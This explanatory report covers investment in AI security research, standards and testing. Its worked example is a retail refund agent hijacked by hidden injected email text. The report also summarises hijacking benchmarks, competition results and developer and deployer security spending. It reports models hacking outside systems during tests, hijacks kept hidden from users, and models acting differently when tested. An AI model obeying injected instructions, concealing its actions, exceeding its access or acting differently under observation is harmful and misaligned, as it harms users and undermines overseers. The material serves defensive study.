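# Investment in AI security research, standards and testing capacity

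## How research, standards and testing reduce deployment risk

Investment in AI security research, standards and testing capacity is meant to reduce the harm that AI systems do once they are in use. It pays for studies of how AI systems fail and how to protect them, written agreements on what adequate protection is, and the people and equipment needed to check whether a particular system has it. AI companies, their business customers, governments and foundations each fund some of this work.

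Deployment is the step at which an AI system goes into real use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. Internal use counts because the leading companies run more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. Deployment risk is the probability of harm from that use combined with the severity of the harm, following the definition of risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, the programs at the core of AI systems, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether it built the system or bought it. For example, a bank that runs its customer chat on OpenAI's model is a deployer. OpenAI is the developer, and it is also a deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

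Harm can come from outsiders, users or the system itself, and one incident may involve more than one of these. Outsiders can attack a system, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from or by feeding it text that changes its behaviour. They can also steal the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it without the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development behind such weights at billions of dollars, which makes them a target for foreign intelligence services. Users can misuse a system to run scams, write malicious software or make sexual images of real people. A system can also act harmfully when nobody has attacked it or asked for harm, as when models under test in 2026 broke into outside companies' computers.

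### What counts as AI security

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, theft and misuse, and protecting other systems from AI that acts harmfully. People often use the same term for AI for security, which is the use of AI to defend ordinary computer systems. For example, a bank might buy an AI tool to sort its network alerts and hire testers to attack its own chatbot. It may budget for both as "AI security", though only the testing addresses the risk from the chatbot. The definition that Gekker and colleagues adopt covers both kinds of work.

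AI safety research is broader than AI security research because it also covers whether a model behaves as its makers intend when no attacker is involved. A study of why chatbots flatter their users, for example, is safety research but would rarely be called security research. Specialists draw the line in different places. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks, and put malicious misuse under "safety". According to Gekker and colleagues, the lack of common terms leaves funders, researchers and policymakers working in separate groups. It also makes a spending total for "AI security" or "AI safety" hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

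### An agent that reads email and issues refunds

A retailer might use an AI agent for customer service. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. This one reads incoming emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A fraudster sends it an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, with an added line in white text on a white background telling it to refund a different order to a new account. If the agent issues that refund, the retailer has suffered a prompt injection, in which text that the system was only supposed to read changes what it does. The attack is called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something it will process, such as an email or a web page.

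Researchers already test for this kind of fraud. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, for AI customer-service agents under pressure to give away money. Its sample messages use false claims of authority, disguised text and demands that the agent forget its rules.

Prompt injection may never be fully fixable, David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, a hacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can stop this completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives a retailer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore recommends that organisations limit what a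 fooled system can do.

Researchers have proposed several defenses against prompt injection, including filters that look for injected instructions and training that makes models give less weight to commands in outside data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested both approaches on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to act. Neither version used the telltale phrases that filters look for. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two filters from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart.

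In one test, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent no replies. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88%. Neither model sent anything when the researchers tried 4,300 injections of the familiar kind. The training seems to have prepared the model for one style of attack but left it open to another.

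Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. The refund is proper if that is true and theft if it is false, but the email reads the same either way. A rule that ignores all such claims blocks legitimate refunds, and a rule that accepts them allows theft. They call the argument informal, and it depends on the agent being unable to check the claim. A retailer's agent usually can, because the retailer can look for the approval in its own records, which a stranger cannot change by sending an email.

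That is close to David C's preferred remedy, which is that a model handling a party's text should have no more power than that party. For the refund agent, this could mean the model reads the email and proposes a refund, then conventional software checks the order, caps the amount and pays only to the card the customer used. People could still lie about a broken kettle, as they could to a human clerk, but they could not redirect somebody else's money.

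### From a remedy to a requirement

A remedy in a research paper protects only the organisations that have read the paper and acted on it. A standard, which is an agreed written specification for a product or process, can bring the remedy to other organisations. Gekker and colleagues say that the writers of an AI security standard have to settle which components need protection, what threatens them, and what protection is adequate in each setting. In the retailer's case, the components would include the refund tool and the customer records, and the threats would include hidden instructions and false claims of approval. Adequate protection has to be defined in terms that an outsider can check, such as "the refund tool pays only to the original card" rather than "the agent shall be secure".

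Standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. The European standards body ETSI has a security baseline for AI systems in general, and David C arranges the advice on prompt injection to match it. In the United States, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, began an initiative on agent standards only in early 2026. At that time, CAISI was still asking the public how to secure agents.

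### From a requirement to a test

Testers then have to check whether the retailer's agent meets the requirement. They can use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Testing capacity is the staff, computing power, secure environments, test material and model access needed for this work.

An early exercise shows how much test results depend on the testers' skill. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, the agency's staff gave an agent legitimate office tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. The agent ran on a 2024 Anthropic model that resisted known attacks well, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body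 that tests advanced models, to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81% against the same model.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. Across five harmful tasks, CAISI found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. A fraudster can send 25 emails almost as easily as one, so a test that tries each attack only once will make the refund agent look more secure than it is.

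Later models resist hijacking better, though not completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models of the time. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts (one in 200) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A retailer would want to know about this seventeenfold difference before choosing a supplier. The paper treats the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks because participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, which real fraudsters seldom can.

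In nearly all the competition's scenarios, an attack also had to be hidden to count: the agent's final reply could give the user no sign of it. A hijacked refund agent might report that it had answered the morning's emails and leave out the extra payment. The organisers therefore used software to check which actions the agent had taken, and judged the reply separately. A retailer testing its own agent needs to check the payments ledger as well as the agent's summary.

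Researchers can use failures like these to choose what to study next. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to CAISI and AISI, which can use it to build harder tests.

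### When one part is missing

The retailer could follow a standard and pass its tests even if nobody had done new research for two years. The standard might require a filter for injected instructions, and the tests might cover only the attacks that the filter's makers had anticipated. The agent would pass, but an email with a plausible claim of approval would still get through. This gap is the most deceptive because the retailer would have met every formal requirement.

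Without standards, each deployer has to work out for itself how much protection is enough, and Gekker and colleagues expect this to lead to duplicated work, uneven protection and openings for attackers. Test results are also much less useful, because nobody has agreed whether an agent that can move money is safe enough to use if 0.5% of attacks on it succeed. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring and could profit from such standards, but the history of SQL injection, an older attack on databases, supports their argument. Hackers knew of it in the 1990s. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

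Without testing, an organisation cannot confirm that an AI system meets a requirement. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Testing also has limits. A red team may find nothing because it lacked time or access, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

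### Why companies may spend too little

If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the retailer loses its own money, so it has good reason to prevent that. But the agent can also read customers' names, addresses and past orders. If an attacker makes it send those out, much of the harm falls on the customers. Economists call this an externality, because the company that decides how much to spend on protection does not bear the whole loss when protection fails. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Legal liability may not fully correct this, because the retailer can blame the developer for a model that is easy to trick, and the developer can blame the retailer for connecting it to the refund system.

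The spending also benefits companies that did not pay for it. Published research, standards and tests are public goods, because one company's use does not reduce what is available to others and it is hard to exclude anyone. A retailer that paid for a study of hijacked refund agents would bear the full cost, while its competitors could read the results for free. Each company does better by waiting for another to pay, so the study may never happen. Governments can provide such work themselves, as CAISI did when it published its improved hijacking tests for anyone to use. Sponsors can also gain a private benefit. AISI and several frontier developers sponsored the hijacking competition, which had a prize pool of only $40,000, and the developers received attack data on their own models.

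Testing also takes time, and a developer that holds back a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Even so, several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without a legal requirement, though Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long run.

The shortfall in security spending should depend on how much of the benefit the spender keeps. A retailer that tests its own refund agent keeps most of the benefit, so the shortfall there should be fairly small. It should be larger for research and standards that everyone can use, and larger still for protecting model weights against foreign governments. Gekker and colleagues estimate that protection this strong would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. Each added layer of protection costs more than the last, while much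 of the benefit goes to the country as a whole.

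## What AI developers spend on safety and security

AI developers publish little about what they spend on safety, so outsiders have few figures for judging whether they spend enough. Possible measures include the computing power, money and staff that go to safety work, and the amount of safety research published. The best single figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026. That figure covers AI safety research in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on security alone.

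### Computing power

Computing power, or "compute", which comes from the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models, is Anthropic's largest expense. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on it in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses. Anthropic also told investors that its customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic cannot sell the compute it uses for safety experiments or use it to build a stronger model, so the way it divides its compute is a fair guide to its priorities.

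The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. Anthropic proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. It gives its own numbers for all three. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August the company's model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development and collaborated with staff on more than 90%. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened each action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in a month, or more than 21,000.

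About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development on 13–20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluations as examples of that work. Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted a project as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

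Anthropic published a second number, 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper report Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* all take it as the safety share of the research that AI agents led. A month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported instead that AI-led research made up 12% of all research compute, which would tell us nothing about safety. The earlier reading is very probably right. Three newsrooms arrived at it within about a day of the announcement, and it also fits a looser Bloomberg report. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of compute went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. ("Monitoring" is too narrow a word for a category that includes interpretability.)

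If so, safety made up twice as large a share of the agents' research as of Anthropic's research overall. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model, as Infobae notes, so a few huge training runs directed by humans would lower the overall share without changing the agents' share. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic delegates its safety work to Claude.

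Safety's 6% share of a company's compute is hard to interpret. A team studying why a model gives deceptive answers might need a few dozen chips and ten excellent researchers, while a team training the next model needs tens of thousands of chips. A company could therefore devote much more than 6% of its talent and attention to safety while giving it 6% of its compute.

A single week is also a small sample. For example, if safety work uses 6 of every 100 research chips and one training run uses 40, safety's share rises to 6 of the remaining 60, or 10%, when that run ends and its chips go to customers, even though the safety teams still use the same number of chips. Anthropic has said it will publish its measures regularly, which would show whether July was typical.

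Some security work uses very little compute. Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services, for example, takes guarded buildings, special hardware and security engineers. A developer could double its spending on that protection without changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

### Money

Anthropic made its accounts public in the autumn of 2026, in the registration statement that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware groups the main costs in it under three headings: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety spending falls under research and development, where it is not separated from the researchers' other work.

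The filing helps convert the 6% into dollars because it shows roughly how much compute went to something other than paying customers. In the first half of 2026, that was at least 73% of an $8.95 billion compute bill, up from at least 56% of $2.33 billion a year earlier. Part of the 73% was free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates at up to $640 million. Excluding that, at least 66% of the bill went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

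A quarterly estimate also requires a quarterly compute bill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 that quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion ÷ 2.08 | about $5.6 billion |
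| Training, research and internal use | 66% of the bill | about $3.7 billion |
| Safety work | 6% of that | about $220 million |

At that pace, Anthropic would spend nearly $900 million a year on compute for safety work, about 4% of its total compute bill.

This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes that figures from one week in July hold for the quarter that ended two weeks earlier, and that a half-year average holds for that quarter alone. It also assumes that safety researchers' chips cost the same as the average, although Anthropic uses four makes of chip and pays extra for compute that it rents at short notice.

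The weakest assumption is that the full $3.7 billion for training, research and internal use counts as "AI research and development" in Anthropic's sense. Some internal use must be ordinary office work. If only half of the total counts, the safety figure falls to about $110 million. The estimate could also be too low, because the 6% leaves out projects that served safety and capability equally. If those took as much compute as the safety projects, including them would double the original estimate to about $440 million. A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic's safety compute cost between $100 million and $500 million in the quarter. This range excludes salaries, outside testers and physical security.

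When a company grows quickly, its safety spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of its compute spending. Anthropic's spending on compute not used to serve paying customers rose from about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $6.6 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety's share of that spending had fallen from 20% to 6%, to use purely illustrative figures, safety spending would still have risen by half, from about $260 million to $390 million. The company could then truthfully announce record safety spending, and a reader without the percentages would not know that safety's share had fallen by more than two thirds.

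### Staff

Some safety work needs people more than chips, so headcounts can capture work that compute figures miss. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The announcement followed incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during security tests.

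The number is hard to use without knowing how many people worked on security before, how many engineers the company employs, and whether the 150 will stay. Outsiders sometimes estimate staffing by counting job advertisements or the names on safety papers, but these methods miss most security engineers, who seldom publish and whose employers have good reason not to describe their work.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative as agents do more of the research. One engineer directing fifty agents may do more work than a team did two years ago. With 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform, how agents are divided between safety and capability work may matter more than how people are. Compute figures capture the division of agents because every agent runs on chips.

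Figures for staff, compute and research spending leave out the sales a company loses when safety work delays a release. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks while it built new safeguards. If the pause delayed a release, any lost sales would be a cost of this kind.

### Publications

Anyone can count a company's publications without its cooperation. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. These totals cover all kinds of research. Finke used Gemini Flash 3, a Google model, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a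 curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's was in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. The result is surprising given that Anthropic later published the 6% figure, and readers of the post soon found reasons to doubt it.

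Someone pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke accepted this and said that a second version would probably have to include those posts. The omission could have affected the downward trend. If Anthropic moved its safety posts to the other site over time, the main blog would show a decline even if the company published more safety research every year.

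Another reader objected that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader thought that only private data could answer the question. For example, if a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all of the first group but only 10 of the second, half of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are. If it then adds 20 product announcements to the same blog, the safety share drops from a half to a quarter without any change in the research.

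Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it treats the risks of Gemini. Finke acknowledged most of these weaknesses, including that a short blog post and a major paper each count as one item. The count is useful mainly as a record of what the companies chose to publish, and is a weak basis for ranking their spending.

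### Other developers, and OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers have no well-known figure for 2026 comparable to Anthropic's 6%. In September, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. In November, it published its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Neither shows what OpenAI spends on safety.

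The November release prompted a useful criticism of compute as a measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation group METR and was writing in a personal capacity. Tenobrus preferred OpenAI's measure to compute alone because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently. If capability researchers learn to get twice as much from each chip and safety researchers do not, safety research with a constant 6% of compute would account for a smaller share of the progress.

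In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

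The pledge would have been hard to enforce even with goodwill. It could have meant using a fifth of those chips in each of the four years, or using less at first and most of the promised compute at the end. It also covered only the compute that OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the promised amount would have shrunk as a share of the total with each new data centre. OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to check its compliance. The 20% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because OpenAI's figure is a share of all compute at a given date and Anthropic's is a share of research compute in a given week.

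### How verified disclosure would work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to make such figures checkable. Its main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models stronger. For that, outsiders need to know where the compute goes, and the same records would show how much goes to safety. A company would log its chip use, classify it, publish the totals, and have an auditor verify them.

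Suppose a team at a developer uses 500 chips for 20 hours to train a model to ignore hidden instructions in emails, the attack that threatened the retailer's refund agent. The job uses 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). Under the proposal, the company's database would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the dates, the person responsible, and the code and data. It would also record which agent started the job, if one did, and any further jobs that this job set off. Without those links, an auditor at a company where agents launch much of the work could find thousands of jobs with no obvious purpose.

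The company would log other uses in the same database. For a customer's conversation with a chatbot, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the text was later used for training. It would keep the transcript unless the customer's contract forbade storage.

To classify its computing jobs, the company first converts all its GPU-hours into the equivalent for one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, including spares and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, a company could hide a training run by reporting the chips as switched off.

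Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. It spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on other research and 4% on software that watches for misuse by customers. The rest serves customers or is idle. One could accurately report this company's safety share as 4% of all compute, 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if the misuse software counts. Two developers' figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute.

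In the third step, the company might publish its totals every two weeks, along with the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If the email training were counted as non-capability work, it could appear on that list, and outside researchers could judge whether it was classified correctly.

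Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents that carry liability for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later moving to financial reports, where the liability is greater. A chief executive who is liable for a figure has a strong reason to check it, although executives could still lie and staff could still deceive them.

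Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check both that the chips in the records did what the company claims and that no chips are missing from the records. The second check may well be harder, since a company could rent compute under another name or use a rival's publicly available model for some of its research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like its own, though how much they can see will matter as much as whether they are there.

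Nobody has yet shown that the scheme would work. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. An error of that size would be tolerable for their purpose of telling whether capability research takes, say, 66% of compute or 20%. It could be too large for measuring safety work, because if they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as the safety share. In a blog version of the proposal, they write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

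### Where safety work ends and capability work begins

Honest people will disagree most about how to classify the spending. The email training makes a model safer, but it also makes it a better product, because businesses will trust it with more tasks. It might even make the model better at telling which instructions matter, which would help with every kind of work. One precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this technique, which later became one of the main ones that made chatbots useful enough to sell.

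Whether the email training counts as safety or capability work depends on the rule used. Anthropic counts a project as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, so a project that is mostly about safety presumably counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. By their rule, Anthropic's safety share for the same week in July would probably have been below 6%.

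*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out requirements for a good rule for labeling work as capability. Cutting the labeled work should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape the label. Experts should also mostly agree on how the rule applies to a given project, even if they disagree about how much that project helps capability.

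The simplest rule that meets all these conditions is to count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield reject it partly because a company under a limit could not then use its remaining compute for extra safety research. They prefer a narrower rule that still counts doubtful cases as capability work. They think misclassifying a safety project as capability work does little harm, but misclassifying a capability project as safety work could defeat the limit. They also propose ignoring work that uses very little compute, since it hardly affects the total.

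This makes sense for slowing AI down, but it makes it harder to know how much a developer spends on safety. Counting every doubtful case as capability spending gives only a minimum for safety spending, and may miss the projects that matter most to deployers, such as the email training. A looser rule overstates safety spending. If investors, regulators or customers start to reward a high safety share, companies will find safety benefits in all sorts of research. A developer could address both problems by reporting mixed projects as a third category and describing a sample of them, so that readers could see how much the total depends on them.

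Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves too hard to apply, narrow safety work could lose its exemption and count as capability work too. Auditors would have fewer disputes to settle, but the published figures would no longer show how much compute went to safety.

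## What companies that use AI spend on securing it

Companies spend about $2.8 billion a year on products that secure the AI they use, just over 1% of their total security spending. The estimate comes from Gartner, a research firm that sells forecasts to technology companies and their customers. Companies that use AI seldom publish such figures themselves. Most other evidence comes from surveys of security chiefs, which cover priorities and practices more often than spending.

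### The market for securing AI

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that the market for securing AI would grow 68.7% in 2027, from $2.835 billion to $4.783 billion. Gartner also puts growth in 2026 at 83%, which implies a market of about $1.5 billion in 2025.

AI application security, which protects AI software that a company has built or bought, is the largest named category, at $508 million in 2026. Usage control ($433 million) governs which AI tools staff may use and what they may type into them. Governance platforms ($275 million) track a company's AI systems and the rules for each, and gateways ($251 million) are checkpoints that requests to a model must pass through. Gartner lists the remaining $1.37 billion, nearly half the total, as "other" and doesn't specify what that includes.

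The newest figure for total security spending is $247.5 billion for 2026, from Gartner's September forecast for clients, as reported in Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* (2026). The blog is one analyst's personal site, but Gartner (2025) publicly forecast a similar $240 billion a year earlier. The AI figures below come from Gartner's November 2026 forecast, reported in Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

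| Gartner's forecast for 2026 | Amount | Securing AI as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | $2.8 billion | |
| "AI cybersecurity" | $51 billion | about 6% |
| All information security | $247.5 billion | 1.1% |
| AI software | $458 billion | 0.6% |
| All AI spending | $2.75 trillion | 0.1% |

The 0.1% figure makes deployers look more careless than they are, because more than half of all AI spending goes on infrastructure, and much of that is cloud companies buying servers for data centres. AI software is closer to what a deployer buys. At the average rate, a company that spends $1 million on AI software spends about $6,000 on products to secure AI.

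The "AI cybersecurity" line probably consists mostly of ordinary security products with AI in them, and it is 18 times too large to be the cost of protecting AI. Gartner expects AI-enhanced products and services to make up 20% of security spending in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. That comes to about $50 billion.

### What security chiefs report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveyed 804 people in 92 countries about their organisations. Of these, 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. This comprised 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assessed them only once. A one-time assessment can go out of date without the customer noticing, because a supplier may replace the model behind a tool without changing the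 tool's name.

The Forum asked separately about using AI for security, which 77% of organisations do, so the 64% is a fairly clean measure of how many try to secure AI. It doesn't measure how much effort they put in. Respondents described their own organisations, and a "process" could be a week of simulated attacks or a form the supplier fills in.

Regular reviews were more common at organisations that called themselves highly resilient (71%) than at those that called themselves insufficiently resilient (20%). This doesn't show that reviews made organisations more resilient, because the insufficiently resilient ones were also more likely to lack the staff they needed (85% against 22%), and a company short of security staff will struggle to carry out regular reviews.

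Fewer companies control what an AI agent does once it is in use. ETR (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders from its own panel, 80% of them directors or top executives. A fifth had no agent-specific controls, and only 3% had deployed them broadly in production. Erik Bradley, ETR's chief strategist, said the control best able to prevent unauthorised actions was also the least common.

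In a 2026 survey of about 300 security leaders, BCG found that 23% monitored or logged their agents and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. The retailer from the earlier example could assess its refund agent before launch, and so be counted in the Forum's 64%, but have no record of what the agent did afterwards.

In ETR's survey, 59% of respondents planned to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI, which put that category ahead of cloud security for the first time. Plans are weaker evidence than purchases, however. ETR also found that 54% were buying "AI-related security tools" or would within six months, but that figure could include AI that looks for hackers on an ordinary network as well as tools that protect AI.

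The best-known budget survey also doesn't separate spending on securing AI from spending on using AI for security. IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 500 US security executives in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 69% put new money into AI, although 55% had flat or reduced budgets. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) gives automated security operations and better identity and access management as examples of AI-related spending.

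Jones also calls AI the top priority for about seven in ten executives, which probably overstates the result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 51% named automation and 39% named identity management, so respondents could evidently choose several areas.

Average spending in the IANS survey rose by 5%, even though more than half of the budgets did not grow. If that is a simple average across companies, the other 45% must have raised their budgets by at least 11% on average. The remaining companies had to fund AI from their existing budgets. Software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In a flat $10 million budget, that shift would leave $600,000 less for staff, outside services and everything else.

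Staff and compensation still take 37% of the budgets in the survey, slightly more than software. Gartner's $2.8 billion covers products, so it leaves out security engineers and the programmers who write a company's own limits on its agents. If staff take the same share of AI security spending as of other security spending, the total is nearer $6 billion, though that is a guess based on American budgets.

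ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) surveyed 201 senior decision-makers at companies with more than 1,000 employees about security budgets and controls. Of these, 58% called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, and 27% had not explicitly accounted for AI in their security architecture or policies. The second figure is more informative, because people who run a department have an obvious reason to call its budget too small, and "AI-related risks" may include attacks by criminals who use AI.

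### Industry, size and region

Retailers and hotels have their own benchmark from RH-ISAC, an industry group through which they share information about threats. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports the benchmark's figures for 2025 but not the number of respondents. Security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue, up from 0.57%, and 5.8% of the IT budget. Total IT spending averaged 3.9% of revenue.

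These averages are inconsistent, because if IT takes 3.9% of revenue and security takes 0.75%, security should be about 19% of IT spending, not 5.8%. This can happen when different companies answer different questions, or when a few unusual companies pull one average up. A retailer with $1 billion in sales and average IT spending would spend $7.5 million on security if it used the average share of revenue, but $2.3 million if it used the average share of IT spending. If it then gave 1.1% of that to products for securing AI, in line with the world average, it would have $86,000 or $26,000 a year. Either amount would buy little if it also had to cover the salary of an engineer to run the products.

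Retail seems to spend less on security than other industries. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports that security accounted for 10.9% of IT spending in the 2025 IANS survey of 587 security chiefs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025) reports that security budgets grew most slowly in healthcare, professional services, and retail and hospitality, and faster than average in finance, insurance and technology. None of these figures shows the cost of securing AI separately. RH-ISAC's members expect to invest more in AI, often by moving existing money, but their AI projects include tools for detecting threats and writing reports.

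Small companies spend a larger share of their revenue on security than large ones, but their budgets are still small. Jones cites IANS security budgets of about $1 million for companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and more than $30 million for those above $10 billion. At those two thresholds, the budgets come to 1% and 0.3% of revenue. A $1 million budget has to cover every laptop, password and backup as well as AI. The World Economic Forum found that 46% of small organisations lacked security skills, compared with 29% of large ones. In the 2026 IANS survey, companies backed by venture capital were more likely to raise their security budgets than listed ones (71% against 52%).

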